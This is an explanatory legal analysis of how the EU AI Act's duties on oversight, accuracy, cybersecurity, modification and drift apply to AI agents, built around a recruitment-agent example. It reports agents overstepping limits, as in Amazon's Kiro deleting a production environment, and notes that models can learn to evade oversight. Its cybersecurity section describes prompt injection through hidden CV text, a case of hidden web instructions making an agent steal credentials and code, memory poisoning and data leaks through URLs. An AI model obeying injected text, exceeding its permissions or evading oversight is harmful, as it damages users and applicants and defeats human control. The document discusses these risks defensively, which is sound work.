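Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances that could lead to risks, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. They must also describe any changes the provider planned at the time of the conformity assessment (Article 13(3)(c)).

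The instructions for the retailer should explain how good the ranking is, that the agent searches the web, what it does when it finds two people with the same name, and which emails it sends without a person approving them first.

It is harder to explain why a candidate came third. A language model can easily produce a reason, but Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations may not reflect the reasoning behind the model's behaviour. A provider could instead show the recruiter which CV passages and web pages the agent used, and state in the instructions that a generated reason may not be the real one.

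Many providers would have to disclose more than they do now. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products that Nannini and colleagues cite, found that fewer than 20% of agent developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. But the survey covers only public disclosures, and companies may tell their customers more.

### Human oversight (Article 14)

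Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Article 14(1)). The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both (14(3)). The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of Article 14(4), under which the people responsible must be able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

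- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises this as a requirement that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes the overseer as a supervisor who can intervene without taking part in every decision. On that view, a recruiter who has to approve each rejection is helping to make the decision rather than overseeing it. The Act does not seem to make this distinction, since Article 14(4)(d) refers to decisions "in any particular situation",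 which could include approvals.

A provider can combine three forms of oversight. With prior approval, the software holds an action until a person confirms it. With live monitoring, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With later review, a person examines the log, either case by case or for patterns.

The difference matters most when an action is irreversible. If the agent sends 500 rejections at one per second and the recruiter notices a mistake after two minutes, pressing the stop button prevents the remaining 380 from going out. The other 120 applicants already have their rejections, and some may accept another job before a correction reaches them. Review after sending would come too late for all 500, so only approval beforehand could have protected everyone.

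This does not mean that every irreversible action needs approval. An automatic confirmation that an application has arrived cannot be unsent, but sending it to the wrong applicant does little harm. Nannini and colleagues consider later review insufficient for an irreversible action only if the provider's risk assessment finds that the remaining risk would be unacceptable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes from the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) that providers also have to design for oversight before an agent acts if reacting to its behaviour is not effective enough.

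Too many approval requests can make oversight worse. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer meets the wording of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. A recruiter who has to confirm each web search will soon click without reading, and will probably approve the agent's rejections of candidates the same way. The EDPS (2025), the EU institutions' data protection authority, adds that organisations may rely too heavily on a system because they assume its human operators will catch any errors.

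It therefore makes sense to reserve approvals for actions with serious and lasting effects. To avoid delaying everything else, Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. The retailer's agent could keep reading new applications while the rejections await approval. The software should then check for changes before sending the rejections, because an applicant may have submitted a corrected CV in the meantime.

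Later review is still necessary because it can reveal problems that don't show up in individual approvals. Each rejection may look reasonable to the recruiter even if the agent rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones. She would see that difference only by comparing a few hundred cases.

Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 14 requires the software to determine the right level of oversight for each individual action. For example, a credit score near the approval threshold would need more scrutiny than a clear case. They add that no existing infrastructure does this. Adjusting oversight for each action would be good engineering, but Article 14(3) refers to the risks, autonomy and context of the system rather than of individual actions, so a provider that decides in advance which types of action need approval could probably comply.

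The provider should enforce whichever form of human oversight it chooses in the software around the model, because models can learn during training to evade oversight. Recital 73 of the Act supports this, stating that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

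Testing whether all this works is difficult. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checks such as whether an operator can take control at any time and whether the system records its actions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that the stop button works, but not that the recruiter will know when to press it. The company could test that by adding deliberately wrong rankings to a trial and counting how many the recruiters catch.

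### Can people halt and undo what an agent does?

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that Article 14 depends on people being able to follow what a system is doing and to halt or reverse its actions, and that people often can't do this with agents. An agent may place orders and make payments faster than anyone can follow, and some of these actions are impossible to undo. There may also be no clearly defined "safe state" to return to.

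In the longer paper, Gardhouse and colleagues add that an emergency shutdown depends on someone anticipating the events that should trigger it. Gardhouse and Oueslati also criticise Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as human attention, when controlling agents requires technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted a live production environment and triggered a 13-hour regional outage. A coding agent is not usually high-risk under the Act, but a high-risk agent with similar permissions could do similar damage before anyone pressed a stop button.

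Article 14 is more flexible than the criticism suggests. The abilities in Article 14(4) apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Point (d) lists reversing an output as one option, alongside disregarding or overriding it. Point (e) requires the system to stop in a safe state, but not to undo everything it has done. For the retailer's agent, a safe state could mean that no further emails go out and all applications remain on file.

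Proportionality also links Article 14 to the Article 9 risk assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the assessment determines which form of oversight a system needs, except in remote biometric identification, where Article 14(5) generally requires two people to verify a match. If a wrong action would do little harm, a stop button and later review may be enough. If the harm would be serious and irreversible, the provider has to reduce the risk in another way, for example by requiring approval, adding a delay before sending or removing the function. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider cannot lawfully sell the agent in that form.

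Article 12 requires automatic logging, Article 14(4)(a) refers to detecting anomalies, and Article 14(3) lets providers build technical measures into the system, so the complaint about missing infrastructure is weak.

The complaint that people cannot follow what agents do is much stronger. Proportionality affects how much oversight a provider needs, but it does not help a person understand a chain of 200 steps in the few seconds before the next step. The provider also depends on the model's developer for information about how the model behaves.

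Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If an agent is moving applicants' files to a new database and stops after deleting the old copies but before saving the new ones, the files are lost. A careful provider would have the agent delete the old copies last. But the provider has to plan for interruptions with every tool the agent uses, and another company's tool may not allow them.

Providers can therefore comply with Article 14, but it doesn't make clear how much oversight is enough. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the harmonised standards to settle this. Fast agents with many external tools may comply only if they are made slower or more limited.

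### Accuracy and robustness (Article 15(1) to (4))

Article 15(1) requires the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use (Article 15(3)).

Gardhouse and colleagues object that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, which many agents' tasks do not have. Their example is an agent that allocates housing assistance and must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. Ranking job applicants raises the same problem. If the software company measured accuracy by comparing the ranking with recruiters' past choices, it would reward the agent for repeating their prejudices.

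Some parts of the task have correct answers, so the company can measure how often the agent extracts a qualification correctly, finds the right person's profile and emails the right applicant. It could declare those figures separately and explain that no comparable figure exists for choosing between two well-qualified people.

Errors also accumulate over long chains of steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 20 steps succeeds about 82% of the time and a chain of 50 steps about 61%. Real agents may correct some of their mistakes, or repeat one through the rest of the chain. The provider therefore has to test whole tasks as well as single steps.

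Under Article 15(4), high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues find this too narrow. They argue that the Act emphasises backup systems and fail-safe plans, and that failures such as changing objectives are largely out of scope. But Article 15(4) provides only that redundancy "may" achieve robustness. An agent that gradually starts to favour quick replies over qualified applicants behaves inconsistently, and the article's general wording seems broad enough to cover it. The bigger problem is probably that there is no agreed way to measure such changes.

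### Cybersecurity and permission limits (Article 15(5))

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists several kinds of attack, such as manipulating training data and designing inputs to make the model err. Nannini and colleagues cite this rule as Article 15(4) instead.

Agents are particularly exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. For example, a job applicant could add a line of white text to her CV telling the agent to rank her first. The recruiter would not see the line, but the agent would read it with the rest of the CV. Gardhouse and colleagues report a real case in which hidden instructions on a website caused Google's Antigravity agent to steal user credentials and code.

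Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the Act for not listing prompt injection. The omission probably matters little in law, because the list is not exhaustive and the general rule covers any attempt to alter a system's outputs. A hidden line in a CV is also arguably an input designed to cause a mistake, which the list does include. The list is less helpful as guidance for providers, since it omits attacks that unfold over several harmless-looking steps.

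No one can reliably prevent a model from following injected instructions, so the provider has to limit what the agent can do if it follows them. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises a user's emails. The provider could write "do not delete or send emails" into the model's instructions. But the model receives both the instructions and the emails as text, so it may follow an email that says the opposite. It may also disobey the instructions by mistake.

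Nannini and colleagues conclude that an instruction in a prompt is not a security control. The provider can instead limit the agent's actions in the surrounding software. The model cannot open a mailbox itself. It only generates a request, such as to read a message, and the software carries it out through the mail service's programming interface. If the provider gives that software read-only access, a request to delete or send an email fails, whatever the model has read or generated.

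They draw further consequences for agents that need broader access:

- An agent should not be able to do anything that the user it works for could not do.
- It should receive credentials only for the action it is about to perform.
- Its permissions should shrink when it handles content from untrusted sources.
- The provider should restrict open-ended abilities, such as running any code the model writes.

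Nannini and colleagues treat enforcement outside the model as a requirement of the Act. The text is less specific and requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". But their conclusion is hard to avoid given Article 9(5), which requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible. Withholding a delete function is technically feasible and usually takes little effort, so a provider would struggle to justify relying only on an instruction not to use it.

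Limiting an agent's permissions does not prevent all harm. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can still leak its contents if it can also open web addresses, because an attacker may get it to put the text into an address it opens. An agent can also do harm with permissions it needs. The retailer's agent has to be able to send rejections, so access control will not stop it from rejecting the wrong person. According to a survey that Nannini and colleagues cite, current defences prevent neither attacks that spread from one tool to another nor the abuse of legitimate permissions.

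The Spanish data protection authority has a rule of thumb for such cases, which Adam Leon Smith reports in his online summary of the study he co-wrote with Nannini and colleagues. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects individuals. The retailer's agent does all three when it reads strangers' CVs, handles their personal data and sends rejections. The rule comes from guidance on data protection law, but it is another good reason to have the recruiter approve the rejections.

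### The provider's continuing duties

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. It covers design, testing, data management, risk management, the handling of modifications and staff responsibilities, in proportion to the size of the company. The procedure for modifications is especially important for agent providers, because a developer can add a tool in a few hours. The quality management system must also cover resources, including security of supply, so a company that depends on one licensed model should probably plan for the model's developer withdrawing it.

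Providers of agents in regulated products often already have a quality management system. Article 17(3) lets them include the elements the AI Act requires in that system, and Article 9(10) does the same for risk management. The Commission will issue guidelines on both provisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's chart *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, throughout its lifetime, and to check whether it still complies. Where relevant, this includes the system's interaction with other AI systems, such as an applicant's agent that writes to the retailer's agent. Much of the data may be on the retailer's servers, so the provider should agree on access before the sale. Monitoring also helps the provider notice when the agent's behaviour has changed enough to require a new assessment.

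The provider bases this work on a post-market monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance on the plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compliance alert, describes the template as voluntary. The deadline falls only three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III systems.

The start date of the monitoring and incident-reporting duties is somewhat uncertain for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, a policy tracker entry, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to products under Section A of Annex I. That would be odd in practice, because Article 72 requires providers to monitor compliance with requirements that do not apply to these products until August 2028.

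Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Systematic discrimination against older applicants could therefore qualify. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than:

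- 15 days after becoming aware of the incident in most cases
- 10 days in the event of a death
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that causation is hard to establish when an incident involves a model, several tools and the customer's settings, often from different companies. The "reasonable likelihood" standard helps because the provider can report without knowing the exact cause. The provider may also submit an incomplete report first (Article 73(5)).

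The provider then has to investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes (Article 73(6)). If the agent updates its own memory, the provider should save a copy of that memory straight away. Developers of the most powerful models have separate reporting duties.

### The deployer's duties (Article 26)

The retailer must use the agent according to its instructions (Article 26(1)) and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (26(2)). A junior recruiter who needs her manager's consent to overrule the ranking would not have the necessary authority.

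The Act seems to require deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers specify, although Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it does not. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to describe those measures, and the deployer must take appropriate steps to follow the instructions. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". If the instructions require approval before rejections go out and the retailer switches it off, the retailer would probably not be complying. The criticism is stronger if the instructions are vague, because the deployer's duty is then vague as well.

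The retailer must also monitor the agent according to its instructions. If the retailer has reason to believe the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use (Article 26(5)). It must report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first. If the agent handles all incoming applications, the retailer needs a way to keep recruiting without it, or it will be reluctant to suspend the agent.

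Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work (Article 26(7)). This would apply if the retailer also used the agent to rank its own staff for promotion. The retailer must also tell outside applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them (Article 26(11)).

However, the retailer does not have to assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights in advance. Article 27 requires this mainly of public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the omission of private employers, and also object that the assessment is periodic while agents change during use. The first point is convincing, since a biased recruitment agent can do as much harm in a large private company as in a ministry. The second matters less if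 the deployer notices when circumstances change and then updates its assessment, as Article 27 requires.

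## When an agent's changed behaviour requires a new assessment

The software company's first conformity assessment of the retailer's agent may not be its last. Under Article 43(4), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after every substantial modification, even if only the current deployer goes on using it. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if:

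- it happens after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment
- it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) discusses a similar ranking tool, which its provider assessed for entry-level jobs at a retailer. The retailer's HR department then uses it to consider existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification. He is less sure about using the tool to rank outside applicants for all the retailer's jobs. That also looks like a new purpose if the provider's instructions limited the tool to entry-level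 jobs.

It is unclear how strongly a change must affect compliance to require a new assessment. Article 3(23) requires that the change actually affects compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under this wording, almost any update to the part of the agent that ranks applicants would require a new assessment. The article takes precedence over the recital, but a provider still has to test the updated agent to find out whether it complies. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

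For most Annex III systems, including recruitment agents, the provider itself decides whether a change requires a new assessment. If an independent body has certified the system, which can happen with biometric systems, the provider must inform that body of any planned change that could affect compliance. According to a guide by AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, the body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

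Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules, which lets a manufacturer reuse earlier tests and documents in a new assessment for anything the modification did not affect.

### Changes planned in advance

When a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications under Article 43(4) if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed them.

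The provider has to state what may change and within what limits. Saying only that the agent "may improve over time" would not be enough, because nobody can assess an unspecified improvement. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one takes more testing but leaves room for later changes.

It is doubtful whether an agent with fixed weights "continues to learn" when it stores notes about its work. This matters less because Article 3(23) excludes planned changes from the definition of "substantial modification" for every kind of system.

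### Five ways an agent can change

The easiest case is an agent that chooses among tools its provider has documented. For example, the retailer's agent might search the web for one applicant but not for the next. Nannini and colleagues regard this as anticipated behaviour, provided that the company foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks. The company also has to consider combinations of tools. An agent with web search and email could start looking up applicants' illnesses and reporting them to the recruiter, using only approved tools but in a way the company had not planned for.

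The rule is also fairly clear if the agent updates its model's weights from user data. If the provider planned and assessed this learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes within the stated limits. Otherwise, the learning is a substantial modification once it affects compliance. Routine retraining is harder to classify. In one of Schnurr's examples, an HR department periodically retrains its tool on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. A provider could plan for this by setting a maximum shift for each group. A plan that specifies only how often to retrain would not cover a fall in accuracy for older applicants.

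An agent might also find a new tool by itself, for example a service in an online directory that scores recorded interviews. If the retailer's agent connects to it and uses the scores in its ranking, this is almost certainly a substantial modification, because the company never planned the connection or tested the scores for accuracy or bias. A tool that only looks up public holidays would probably not affect compliance.

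It is debatable how far a provider can approve tools it has not seen. For a category such as "any read-only calendar service", it could test a few examples, but "any tool the agent finds useful" is too vague to assess. The simplest solution is for the surrounding software to block every tool not on the provider's list.

Memory that accumulates across sessions is more contested. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly moves applicants with career gaps down the list, and the agent stores a note that this customer prefers uninterrupted careers. Months later, the agent ranks parents who took leave lower, although nobody has changed the model, tools or code. The company could argue that the system has not changed, because the memory function works as assessed and the notes are only data, like the CVs.

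But a CV affects one applicant, while the note affects every later ranking, much as a setting would. Schnurr recognises that an HR department can change a system's risk profile just by adjusting its scoring weights in the vendor's settings, though he leaves open whether that is a substantial modification. When memory influences the ranking, it seems right to treat its contents as part of the system. The company could avoid the dispute by letting the agent remember only harmless details, such as preferred interview times.

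Replacing the underlying model is contested for a different reason. The company cannot foresee how a future model will behave, but it can plan a procedure, such as requiring any new model to match the old one's results on the same tests before it goes live. Schnurr's medical example supports this approach. The provider of a system that estimates surgical risk recalibrates its model under a change plan it declared in advance, and Schnurr considers the update unlikely to be a substantial modification. But recalibrating a model is a smaller change than replacing it, so a court might not accept a plan that covers any future model.

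Without such a plan, the company should assume that a new model requires a new assessment unless its tests show that compliance is unaffected. If its software always calls the supplier's latest model, the agent may change without the company knowing, so the company should request a fixed version where the supplier offers one. Schnurr points out that even trying the new model on a few customers first could count as deploying a modified system, because the Act's exemption for research before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

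A change to one system can also affect another. In the medical example, the new risk scores feed into separate systems that advise on anaesthesia and monitor patients after surgery. The providers of those systems have changed nothing, but their products may now receive scores outside the range they tested. An agent that relies on another company's CV-reading service could have the same problem. In such cases, it is unclear which system, if any, has been modified.

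All five cases assume that the agent had an initial assessment, against which it can be compared. The meeting version of the office assistant never had one, because it is not high-risk. If it began comparing job applicants unprompted, its intended purpose would arguably stay the same, because the provider specifies that purpose. Schnurr therefore asks the Commission to clarify how the Act applies when an agent's effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

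### The Blue Guide and gradual change

The Act took the concept of substantial modification from EU product law, and the Blue Guide contains a test for applying it to software. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, an update creates a new product if it meets three conditions:

1. It modifies the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
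2. It changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk.
3. Someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

This test works well for an update with a version number. If the company releases version 2.1 on 1 March, it can compare it with version 2.0 and decide before the release whether the risk has increased. An agent with memory may change by only a single note from one day to the next, and no single note makes it a new product, so there is no release date before which the company can make this comparison.

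Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. They also find it unclear whether a product becomes "available" again when it changes during use. Article 43(4) largely resolves this for high-risk AI, because it requires a new assessment whether or not the provider distributes the modified system further. It remains unclear when a gradual change becomes a modification.

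The company should compare each state of the agent with the version it originally assessed, not only with the previous state. If it tolerates a monthly increase of up to 0.5 percentage points in the share of qualified applicants whom the agent wrongly rejects, ten monthly increases of 0.4 points would all pass, even though together they add 4 points.

Schnurr suggests that the Commission could introduce a periodic check of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. He wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems, and the check would prevent abuse of that exemption. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule, but the concern is reasonable because a provider that needs a new assessment for every security fix may postpone the fix.

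### Drift that the provider cannot trace

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour that nobody deliberately made. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if its drift is untraceable. Their argument has four premises:

- The provider must be able to show that the agent's behaviour stays within the limits it assessed.
- Without records that let the provider replay the agent's tool choices, memory updates and policies, it cannot distinguish drift from normal variation.
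- A provider that cannot detect drift fails the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring.
- These requirements are already binding.

The duty to show that an agent's behaviour stays within limits follows from Article 15, on consistent performance, and Article 72, on monitoring after release. Neither article requires proof for every action, so regular samples should be enough if they are large and realistic.

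The claim about replayable records is too strong, because the company could detect a change in the agent's behaviour without reconstructing how it reached its rankings. The company could give the agent the same test applications every month and check whether the rankings had changed by more than chance would explain. But it would need to test a copy of the agent's current state, including the memory built up at the retailer. A fresh copy without the note about career gaps would pass, while the agent in use continued to disadvantage parents.

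A provider probably could not comply with Articles 15 and 72 if neither records nor tests would reveal a serious change in the agent's behaviour. This rules out certain designs, but not all high-risk agents. If an agent has a fixed model, a closed list of tools and no memory between sessions, its behaviour can change in far fewer ways, although the websites it reads will still change.

The requirements were not yet binding when Nannini and colleagues published their study, though its argument assumes they were. The AI Omnibus has since postponed them. Until they apply, selling a recruitment agent does not breach them merely because its drift is untraceable. The argument is best understood as a warning about what providers need to build before then.

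### Measuring drift

Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath of systems in which several language-model agents work together. Rath introduced an Agent Stability Index and distinguished semantic drift, coordination drift and behavioural drift. Rath found that performance declined measurably but not linearly, and that current monitoring tools are not designed to detect this decline. A provider therefore cannot assume that an agent that changed little in its first three months will change as little in the next three.

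Such an index can help a provider notice a change, but it cannot show whether the change affects compliance. An agent could become less consistent in its wording without treating any applicant differently. It could also rank applicants very consistently while discriminating against older ones. Nannini and colleagues add that hardly any validated methods exist for evaluating multi-agent systems, because tools and agents vary and results are hard to reproduce.

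One recommended approach is for providers to save versions of the agent's tool list, memory and policies at set intervals, measure its behaviour against the assessed baseline, and set thresholds that trigger a reassessment. Providers should also have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23).

For the retailer's agent, each saved version should also identify the model and the instructions it receives. If the ranking changes, the company can restore the old memory or the old model in a test to see which caused the change. As with the logs, the company should restrict access to these copies and delete them when it no longer needs them.

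The baseline should include the results that matter for compliance, such as how often the agent contacts the wrong person and how it ranks different groups. Suppose the agent shortlisted 20% of older applicants in a very large test before release. If a later test includes only 100 older applicants, chance alone could produce any result between about 12% and 28%. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 17.5% to 22.5%. (Both are 95% ranges and assume independent results.) A real fall to 15% could easily go unnoticed in the smaller test but would stand out in the larger one.

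If an agent's behaviour crosses a threshold, the company should investigate, though it may still conclude that the agent complies. It should set the thresholds before release, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose limits that the agent already meets. Even good thresholds can miss some changes. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of cases in which attackers planted information in an agent's memory that altered its behaviour only under specific conditions. A fixed set of test applications would reveal this only if it included those conditions, so the company should also check the agent's memory and review samples of its real decisions.

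### Agents already on the market

Some providers will not need even a first assessment in December 2027, because the grace period in Article 111(2) covers types and models already on the market until their design changes significantly. If the software company lawfully sells its agent to one retailer in November 2027, it can sell the same agent to others in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

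This rule is harder to apply to software than to lifts, because the company may give each retailer a different set of tools. The AI Omnibus does not specify how much two agents can differ and still be the same "type and model". An extra calendar connection probably makes no difference, but a version that also analyses interview videos is hard to describe as the same model.

Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes in their designs" rather than substantial modifications. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance, so the five cases above are a reasonable guide. If the company adds an interview-scoring tool in March 2028, it will probably lose the grace period. The same may happen if its supplier withdraws the old model and the company has to use a new one.

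The equivalence is imperfect because an agent under the grace period may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no record of which changes the provider planned. A provider that wants to rely on the grace period should therefore document the agent's model, tools, memory functions and intended purpose before the deadline. Otherwise it will struggle to show later that the design has stayed the same.

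Drift is again the hardest case. In ordinary language, an agent that fills its memory as its provider intended has not changed its design, even if its rankings have changed a great deal. But if a significant design change means the same as a substantial modification, serious drift could end the grace period without any action by the provider. The first reading fits the wording of Article 111(2) better, but it means an older agent could drift further than a newly assessed one before the Act required its provider to respond.

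Only changes made from the relevant date onwards count under the grace period, so providers can redesign their agents freely until then. This gives them a reason to release agents before December 2027 and to avoid major improvements afterwards, including some that would make the agents safer. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the systems haven't changed. An agent that ranks applicants for a city council will have to comply by then, while the same agent at a private retailer could remain exempt indefinitely.

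## Harmonised standards and conformity assessment

If the software company cannot use the grace period, it must complete a conformity assessment before it sells the retailer's agent. It must then judge whether its logs record enough for Article 12 and whether recruiters can intervene well enough for Article 14. Harmonised standards should turn such questions into specifications a company can test against. By early December 2026, only one harmonised standard appears to have legal effect, and it deals mainly with the company's procedures.

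Under Article 40(1), a system that conforms to a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites the standard. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If the software company follows a cited logging standard, an authority has to show that its logs are insufficient, whereas without such a standard the company has to persuade the authority that they are sufficient.

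### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The European Commission made its first request for AI standards, M/593, in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced it with M/613. The decision formally repeals M/593, although CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls M/613 an amendment. The Commission kept the same list of standards but adapted their required content to the final Act. It also set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, which CEN and CENELEC missed.

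Standardisation request M/613 covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and objectively verifiable criteria, so a standard that only required providers to keep "adequate" logs would not satisfy the request.

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, research and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings to check that the drafts fit the Act, but they do not write them.

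The quality-management standard, EN 18286, is the first to have gone through the whole procedure:

1. A JTC 21 working group writes a draft.
2. National standards bodies invite comments on it in a public enquiry. For EN 18286, this began on 30 October 2025, according to the catalogue entry for the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*.
3. JTC 21 revises the draft and the national bodies hold a formal vote. A later catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that this vote closed on 11 June 2026.
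4. CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish the standard. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July and announced its publication in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard meets the legal requirements it aims to cover. If so, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert records that it did this for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

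In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed drafts to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, though EN 18286 still went to a vote.

The shortcut can delay corrections. According to CEN-CENELEC, comments from a positive enquiry will go into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 will begin preparing immediately after publication. If someone points out during the enquiry that the logging draft handles tool calls badly, the first published version may still contain the flaw. That seems acceptable when the alternative is no standard at all, because the Commission can still refuse to cite a seriously defective text.

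The Commission cited EN 18286 eleven and a half months after its enquiry began. The risk-management draft dates from May 2026, so at the same pace the Commission would cite it in the spring of 2027, or somewhat earlier without a vote. Providers of recruitment agents would then have about seven months to apply it before the high-risk rules start.

M/613 expires on 28 February 2027. If JTC 21 has not finished by then, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request again. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission has also proposed to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say in it. The reform is unlikely to help the current drafts because it is still a proposal.

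### Which drafts outsiders can read

JTC 21's working drafts circulate only among its members, so outsiders cannot check claims about what they contain. Enquiry drafts are open to comment through the national bodies, and online catalogues offer free extracts from some of these drafts. Published standards are for sale. The European Commission notes in M/613 that people may also request access to harmonised standards under EU transparency law, because the Court of Justice found in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

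That judgment helps people read a finished standard, but it does not help them follow how JTC 21 wrote it. In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed this problem. The concern is reasonable because private standards bodies decide in practice what "effective" oversight or "appropriate" accuracy means, and the people an agent ranks have little influence over those bodies.

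### The standards and their status

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the enquiry draft of prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the draft on logging, and its *prEN 18282* (2026) is the draft on cybersecurity. The Slovenian editions of these last two are dated 1 July 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Main provision | Status in December 2026 |
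|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 | Published in July, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Draft of May 2026, sent out for enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 | Draft, national edition of July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15(1) to (4) | In development, not cited |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Draft, national edition of July 2026 |
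| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Article 10 | In development, not cited |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 | In development, not cited |

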